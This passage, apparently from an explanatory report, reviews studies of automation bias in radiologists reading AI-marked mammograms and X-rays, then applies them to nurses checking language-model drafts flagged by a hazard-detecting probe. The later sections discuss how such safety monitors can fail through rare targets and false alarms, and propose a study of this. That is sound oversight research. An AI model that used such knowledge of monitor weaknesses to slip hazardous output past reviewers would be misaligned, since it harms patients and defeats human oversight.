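Gommers concludes that radiologists are prone to automation bias regardless of when the AI's marks appear. The AUROCs support this, but the experiment was too small to show that timing makes no difference. The published percentages imply that the AI missed only nine cancers. Nine radiologists read each one, so the last row corresponds to 22, 16 and 10 correct recalls out of 81. Hiding the marks may have halved the harm, but the difference could also be due to chance. In both sessions with AI, the radiologists also saw the AI's overall category for each examination as soon as they opened it, so they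 never formed an opinion before seeing the AI's.

The 48 examinations that the AI got wrong were also hard for the radiologists, who scored 0.383 on them without any AI, which is worse than guessing. Much of the poor performance in such experiments would therefore occur even if nobody saw the AI's output.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared showing radiologists AI advice at the start with showing it only after they had made a provisional decision. Radiologists who decided first took no longer, but they found the advice less useful. That second result is hard to interpret, because someone who has already decided has less need of advice. Seven of the nine radiologists in Gommers's study preferred some delay, with marks shown on request.

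A second opinion can change people's judgments even when it arrives after they have made them. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (2022), doctors read chest X-rays alone and then with software. They missed 117 abnormalities when reading alone and corrected 78 of these misses with the software. They corrected 74% of their misses when the abnormality was distinct and 55% when it was faint. Experts corrected about the same share as non-experts.

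A clinic could also withhold the AI's signal until colleagues discuss a case, as in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. But every examination followed the same procedure, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists would have dismissed fewer of the AI's flags if they had seen them earlier.

### A score or a yes/no mark

People who see a yes/no verdict have to work out how much to trust it. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), radiologists saw a system's false alarm rate along with its verdict. They took the rate into account when the system reported cancer but not when it reported none. Ignoring the rate in the second case does little harm. If it rises from 5% to 30%, the chance of cancer after a negative verdict rises by only about a third, because that chance depends mainly on how many cancers the system misses.

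*The message matters* (2024) found that changing the wording of a yes/no verdict affected how well people detected cancers when cancers were rare. A numerical score gives more information, but Taib's healthy woman with scores of 35 shows a possible drawback, since a reader may treat a low score as an all-clear. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested guarding against automation bias by showing the system's confidence, explaining its reasoning and making users feel accountable, but the experiment did not test any of these.

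### Rare hazards and unreliable alarms

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is involved. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for particular objects missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in 100 did. Using a machine to sort cases changes how rare the targets are, but often not by much. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's calculation that removing half of the examinations from a screening programme would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

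A probe would have a much larger effect in the triage clinic. In the earlier worked example, just over half of the flagged messages are hazards, compared with 6 of the 899 unflagged ones. A nurse who reads only the flagged messages would see hazards often enough to stay alert, but a nurse who checks the unflagged ones would almost never see a hazard and would be more likely to miss it than if the clinic had not sorted the messages.

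Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. The 70% threshold is a poor guide for a safety monitor, because when hazards are rare, a probe can be right about 95% of the time even though nearly all its flags are false.

The break-even point also depends on how people use the aid. If an aid raises sensitivity by some gain on the hazards it catches and lowers it by some loss on those it misses, it helps overall only if it catches more than

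loss / (gain + loss)

of the hazards. In Gommers's experiment, showing marks on request raised sensitivity by 4.2 points on the cancers the AI caught and lowered it by 7.4 points on those it missed, so the AI had to catch 64% of cancers to break even. When the marks appeared at once, the gain was 1.2 points and the loss 14.9, and the break-even point was 93%. The AI caught 88%. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the percentages only illustrate the point that the same software could help in one design and harm in another.

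### How far the laboratory differs from the clinic

About half of the women in several of these experiments had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, which may make radiologists more willing to recall patients. The researchers also included far more machine errors than a working system should make. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in Taib's the AI was wrong on almost half of the cases. It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors might make readers more cautious, in which case they would follow a usually reliable system more readily. In the Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* (2026), readers followed deliberately wrong advice in only about a third of cases.

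Readers in an experiment also know that researchers are watching and that no patient will suffer from a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and that participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays in hospital. These results suggest that participants made a normal effort, but they don't show how people behave after months with a system that is nearly always right. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib's readers had little experience with AI. Hall also quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that experienced readers used to a good system might overlook a decline after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases.

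Moving from images to a language model's answers is a larger step. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text worsens automation bias, but reports no studies that tested this directly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists received right and wrong advice from a language model, and adopting a wrong suggestion counted as automation bias. The trainees received one opinion from a machine.

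A nurse reviewing a flagged draft receives two conflicting opinions, the draft and the flag, and may discount the flag if the draft looks sensible. When there is no flag, the two opinions agree, which gives the nurse two reasons to relax. To measure these effects, researchers could give nurses the same messages alone, with the draft, and with both the draft and the probe's result. The study should include enough cases where the draft and the probe are both wrong.
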